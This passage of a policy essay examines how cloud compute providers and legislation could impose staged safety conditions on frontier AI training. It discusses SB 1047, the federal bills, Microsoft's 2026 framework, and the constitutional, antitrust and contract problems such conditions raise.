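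Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued in December 2026 that governments should determine which AI risks to permit and which to put off limits to private parties. Microsoft would be one of the providers refusing service under such rules. Smith wrote that the technology sector had built a system "no one within it controls or feels fully accountable to address", according to Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*. If governments made these decisions, a provider's job could resemble that of an American electricity utility, which doesn't write the wiring code or inspect the wiring, but commonly waits for an inspector's approval before connecting a new building.

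Others hold that infrastructure companies should serve every lawful customer and leave law enforcement to the state. Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites from attack, has made a well-known version of this case. In 2017 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, dropped a neo-Nazi site, then told his staff that he had done it in a bad mood and that nobody should have that power. In 2022 the company compared its security services to a telephone line, which the phone company does not cut off if a customer says hateful things. On this view, a developer training a model has broken no law, so its provider should not demand a safety report. If training is too dangerous, legislators can restrict it and the provider will obey.

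Cloudflare made an exception to this principle within days of making the telephone comparison. It blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment campaigns, citing an immediate threat to human life. The comparison is also weaker for AI training than for speech, because a staged condition would apply to every large run whatever the customer's opinions, and a model that is good at hacking could endanger the provider's other customers. But supporters of the principle are right that a few companies would have great power over a lawful activity. They object mainly to conditions that the provider invents, and can accept ones that a statute requires.

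### Federal reporting rules for foreign customers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train models with potential for malicious use. The Commerce Secretary was to set the compute threshold. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 to carry out the order. Providers would have reported the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

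The draft rule would not have covered training by American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would have required providers to report training runs rather than refuse them. The reporting requirement also depended on whether a model could aid malicious cyber activity, which included spreading misinformation and knocking websites offline. The Commerce Secretary would have decided which models qualified. A provider that cannot see its customers' code or data would have had trouble applying this test.

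When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order. The proposed rule also drew on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, calling for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The revocation therefore weakened the basis for the reports on training more than the basis for the identity checks. Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025.

Bills on remote access to chips would regulate the same customers through export controls. These controls cover the shipment of an advanced chip to China, but a Chinese company can often rent the same chip in a data centre elsewhere. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such remote use. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024, but it lapsed, and supporters introduced another in 2025. Under the Act, a provider might need a licence to serve certain foreign customers.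 This condition on access to compute would depend on who the customer was and where it was based, and a safety evaluation would not necessarily satisfy it.

### California's shutdown requirement

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, came closer to a staged safety condition. An analysis for the California State Assembly described "know your customer" duties for operators of computing clusters, including the ability to shut down resources used to train an advanced model. The bill's text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI legislation. When a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", the operator had to have written procedures to:

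- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, repeating this before each later use of that size;
- keep the IP addresses that the customer used for access, with dates and times;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- promptly shut down any resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

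Until 2027, a covered model was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or a sufficiently large fine-tuned version of such a model. A computing cluster was a set of machines on a very fast network that could theoretically perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second at peak.

Under these definitions, a model could have been covered even if the cluster that trained it was not. The 40,000 chips in the earlier worked example have a combined peak of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, less than half the cluster threshold. The ninety-day run uses 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations and costs $216 million, so the model would have been covered, but the duties would not have applied to the operator unless those chips shared a network with enough others to reach the threshold. A trigger based on a customer's total chip-hours would have avoided this gap.

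The bill also set staged duties for developers, who had to adopt a safety protocol before training and assess whether the model could cause critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. From 2026 they would also have needed an independent audit every year. But the operator had no duty to ask whether the developer had done any of this, and the bill contained no rule on when to use the shutdown capability. A shutdown would most likely have come through the courts. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction against the developer, and the operator would already have had the means to stop the machines.

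The penalties would have done little to deter a large provider. A first violation of the operator's duties carried a fine of up to $50,000, about half an hour's rent for the cluster in the worked example. Fines for related violations could total at most $10 million. A developer whose violation caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first offence, or $21.6 million in the example.

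Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, regulates large frontier developers.

### The bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The duties the paper describes fall on developers, and it mentions none for compute providers.

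| Proposal | Who evaluates the model | What the government could do | Possible effect on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | None described |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a model needs before release | None described |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Block models that fail government standards | Limits on the inputs to frontier development |

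The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a staged condition because evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs a developer uses to build them. Compute is the easiest of those inputs to measure. A regulator that limited compute would want the providers' billing records, since a developer could hardly exceed the limit on rented machines without being billed for it.

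The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The run in the worked example could finish six times in that period. None of the three proposals is law. Like the remote-access bill of 2025, they will lapse if they have not been enacted when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

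California also has a new bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Large developers would have to publish monthly reports showing how much of their compute went to running models for customers, how much to research and development, and how much to reducing risks. The bill would also limit how much computing power they could devote to making their systems more capable. Independent verifiers would check the reports. They could compare the total compute reported with cloud bills, but would need workload classification or the developer's own records to check how much went to each purpose.

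All of these proposals regulate developers directly. This is a large advantage over a usage agreement because a statute can apply to Google, Meta and SpaceX, which train mostly on their own chips and so have no provider that could refuse them. Providers could still help the regulator by revealing large training runs that developers had not declared and by carrying out orders to stop them. They could do both with the billing records and control over access they already have, without judging anybody's model.

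### Microsoft's December 2026 framework

Smith (2023) told a Senate committee that AI developers should have to "know their customer, their cloud, and their content". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) gives compute providers a more definite role. They would take steps to identify who is obtaining frontier-scale compute and who ultimately controls that access. They would also monitor the customer's later activity for signs of compromise, evasion or serious misuse. The same duties would apply to companies that give customers elevated access to high-risk capabilities. Abdullahi's *Microsoft Urges Congress to Pass AI Safety Legislation in Early 2027* (2026) describes these checks as "risk-based", meaning that riskier access would require more scrutiny.

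Microsoft's proposal would make government testing mandatory before the most advanced models are released. The developer would also do its own rigorous evaluation, and qualified outside organisations would assess the model. Governments would set the standards and keep authority over the most consequential decisions. Unlike a staged condition, the proposal requires the government test before release, after the developer has used the training compute.

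The framework is more relevant to training where it covers capabilities that may be too consequential for private companies to control. Microsoft wants legislation to give governments powers in advance, so that they could respond in steps. They would first require more information, testing, safeguards and monitoring, and could set conditions on deployment. If necessary, they could then restrict access to resources such as computing power, or permit stronger public control. If a developer rents its machines, the obvious way to restrict its computing power would be to issue an order to the provider. This would create a staged condition, with the government deciding when the provider had to refuse.

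Smith went further in interviews and in the blog post that accompanied the framework. *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants to keep private companies away from AI designed to break encryption and from AI that improves itself with unlimited compute and no meaningful human oversight. He suggested that lawmakers consider limiting how much compute companies use for the most advanced AI. He told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030, "maybe that compute should be in a national lab".

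Critics doubt Microsoft's motives. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, accuses the company of double standards and says its push for rules looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Customer checks do cost small cloud companies proportionately more, because they spread the cost of lawyers and software over fewer customers. Microsoft could also gain from a cap on frontier compute, since its models are less advanced than the leading developers' models.

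But the accusation does not fit every part of the plan. Constantin reports that Microsoft would apply government testing only at the "true frontier" and would exempt open-weight models so that smaller developers don't face rules they cannot meet. A cap would also reduce sales to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among Microsoft's largest cloud customers. The exemption for open-weight models may be the more serious weakness for safety, because nobody can recall the weights after publication. Microsoft's interests do not make its proposals wrong, but they are a good reason to examine who the proposals would burden.

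Some of the developers that would have to comply have spoken in favor of testing. Anthropic's head of public policy welcomed the growing support for mandatory testing, Giella reports, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. OpenAI also supports independent testing and capability thresholds, but is more cautious about letting the government block a model. A developer that publicly supports a testing law would find it awkward to refuse a similar term in its cloud contract.

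### How the objections divide

Some objections apply only if the provider writes the condition, while others apply whoever writes it.

| Objection | Condition set by the provider | Condition set by law |
|---|---|---|
| The provider is policing lawful customers | Applies | Largely disappears, because the legislature has made the rule |
| Checks invade confidentiality | Applies through contracts and customers' trust | Applies, with constitutional limits as well |
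| Competition law forbids joint refusals | Applies if providers act together | Mostly disappears if the statute requires refusal |
| The terms change without consent | Applies mainly to customers on standard terms | Applies, since neither party chose the change |
| The developer cannot appeal | Applies unless the contract provides an appeal | Applies to informal pressure, less to a statute with court review |
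| Rules differ from place to place | Applies between providers | Applies between states and countries |

### Confidentiality and the US Constitution

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing, and a provider that demanded to inspect a developer's weights would undermine that product. The sample clause avoids this problem because the provider receives only the number of chip-hours used and an evaluator's report.

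A law raises a further difficulty under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict a company acting for its own reasons. Lu explains that if a company searches mainly to help the government, it becomes the government's agent and the constitutional limits apply to it. Courts use different tests to decide when this has happened. Those in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the home states of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, consider whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends.

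Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but several courts have held that companies searching voluntarily are not government agents. In one case, Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose was enough to show that it was not one. A cloud provider could similarly say that it demands safety evaluations to protect its network and its other customers. If a new law required it to inspect training data it had never looked at before, that explanation would be much harder to believe.

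Informal government pressure would make it less clear whether a provider was inspecting models for itself or for the government. Suppose the White House privately urged every cloud company to inspect its customers' models, and they all agreed. Each company might call its policy voluntary, but a developer could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf. A published statute with limits on what providers may collect would at least let a court see what the government had required.

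Fourth Amendment protection depends on what the provider hands over as well as who asks for it. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the telephone numbers a person dialled, because the caller had given them to the phone company, which recorded them for its own business. Lu reasons that the amount of compute a customer buys and the customer's usage logs would probably also be unprotected. Lu thinks encrypted models and training data should keep their protection, because encryption is a deliberate step to keep other people out. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting a document, like translating it into another language, does not make it constitutionally private. The courts have not settled how this applies to data in the cloud.

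Consent could avoid some of the uncertainty, but courts disagree about whether accepting standard terms counts as consent. One federal court held that a customer had agreed to Microsoft's search of his online folders by accepting its terms. In another case, an appeals court found that people could still expect their email to be private even though the terms gave the provider access to it. A staged condition in a negotiated contract would be better evidence of consent than terms someone clicked through, because the developer's lawyers would have read it and it could state exactly which records might go to the government.

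Appeals courts disagree about whether the government needs a warrant to open a file that a provider's software flagged but no employee viewed. The same question could arise if a classifier flagged a training run and officials asked to see the model. A provider should therefore be ready to hand over the billing records and let the government go to a judge for anything more.

The First Amendment may also limit what a law can make a provider report. Governments can generally require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is not excessive. Lu thinks a report that a training run used a certain amount of compute would probably qualify. Whether the model could help criminals is a matter of judgement, so a court might be stricter about a duty to report that. This is another reason to leave the judgement to an evaluator.

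Lu also argues that forcing providers to build a way around their own encryption would be unconstitutional, because it would compel them to write code that contradicts their promises to customers. This argument is more speculative. Apple made a similar one in 2016, when the FBI wanted software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in by other means and the court never fully resolved the question. Some scholars think purely functional code is not protected speech. A staged condition can avoid the dispute, since an evaluator can test the model with the developer's consent, if necessary inside the sealed hardware described earlier.

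### When competitors agree to refuse a customer

A condition works best if all the large providers adopt it, but an agreement between them to do so could break US competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a familiar example is competitors agreeing to refuse a customer. A provider that decides alone runs much less risk. Parler's competition claim against Amazon failed at the preliminary stage largely because Parler could not show that Amazon had made such an agreement.

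The closest precedent is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), in which a manufacturer alleged that a trade association had denied its gas burner a seal of approval and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The association said it tested for safety, among other things, but the manufacturer claimed that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced the results. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. If cloud companies that train their own models agreed to withhold compute from any developer without a certificate, a refused developer could make almost the same complaint.

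A good motive might not legally justify an agreement among providers to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society said that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court would not accept competition itself as the danger. Providers would be in a similar position if they argued that they had to stop competing over safety terms because that competition led to unsafe models.

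Providers could reduce the risk by letting an independent body set the standard, applying it equally to their own models, and deciding individually whether to require it. The tests would need published criteria and a way to challenge a result. Providers should not discuss prices or particular customers with one another. A provider would still have to pay lawyers to defend these precautions.

A statute that required the refusal would remove most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement. A request from officials would protect them less. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had known of it and tacitly approved. Cloud companies should therefore be careful about relying on a White House accord that is only "morally binding". If Congress wanted them to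 coordinate without passing a full safety law, it could grant a limited antitrust exemption.

### Changing the terms after the customer has signed

A developer that has moved its data and software to one provider cannot easily reject a new term. AWS's standard agreement lets the company post a safety condition and apply it at once, even to a customer that planned its project under the old rules. The fairest solution is to apply a new condition only to new orders, or to give existing customers notice and let them leave without paying for unused capacity. A start-up halfway through a training run could then finish it.

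Frontier developers negotiate their contracts, so a provider cannot impose a new condition on them without their agreement. Requiring their agreement answers the objection about consent, but it delays the condition for the customers where it matters most.

A law can override both kinds of contract. SB 1047, for example, would have voided terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to people in exchange for access to its products. The Constitution's Contract Clause limits how far states may interfere with existing contracts, but it does not apply to Congress. A valid law could still leave the parties arguing over who pays for idle machines. Many contracts excuse a party when a government order prevents it from performing, so a provider forced to withhold service might also lose the customer's payments. A well-drafted statute would settle who pays or give the parties time to amend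 their contracts before it took effect.

### Appeals

Parler sued after Amazon suspended it, but the hearing came after the site had gone offline. Even a successful lawsuit might be useless to a developer if a competitor released a model before the ruling. An agreement that requires staged checks therefore needs an appeal process that takes days rather than months.

British construction contracts offer a possible model. Either party can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The parties must comply with the decision unless a court or arbitrator later changes it. For the cluster in the worked example, 28 idle days would cost about $67 million. Under the sample clause, the customer would pay about $50 million of that and the provider about $17 million. Both would have good reason to agree, before training began, on a shorter period and an adjudicator with technical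 knowledge.

Government decisions ought to be easier to challenge, since officials normally have to give reasons and answer to a court, but the informal system of 2026 has not worked that way. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that critics saw it as a licensing regime with no legislation behind it. The government had not published which models it would examine next or who counted as a "trusted partner" that could receive a model early. Smith said the government lacked the tools it needed. He later praised the administration for informally making companies delay products and do more testing, Giella reports, though his company was asking for a law to replace that approach.

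Appeals can also make the system more lenient. A developer that fails an evaluation has a strong reason to appeal, but when a dangerous model passes, neither the developer nor a provider that wants its business is likely to complain. If only refusals are reviewed, evaluators may learn that approving a model is safer for them. A law could let a regulator review approvals too, while a private contract could do so only if both companies agreed.

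### Different rules in different countries

The run in the worked example would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on day 9 and California's threshold of 10²⁶ on day 85. A company working in both places could face two sets of duties almost eleven weeks apart. Rules within the United States may become just as complicated, because none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

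Rules that differ between countries are also easier to avoid, because a customer that fails an identity check in one country can apply through a subsidiary in another. Microsoft proposes a common minimum for customer checks, covering when to investigate further, how to verify a company's real owners, what to monitor and which records to keep. It also proposes that governments recognise one another's evaluations where the requirements and methods are equivalent. Smith compares this to aviation, where countries have agreed on common safety standards, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate.

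An American cloud company could create some uniformity on its own by using the same contract in Virginia and Frankfurt. But foreign governments may not welcome an American safety rule imposed through a supplier's contract. After Washington forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, a French politician likened the shutdown to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called it a lesson in relying on too few providers, according to The Next Web. A condition that let developers choose among accredited evaluators in several countries would be easier for those governments to accept and give them less reason to build clouds where the condition did not apply.
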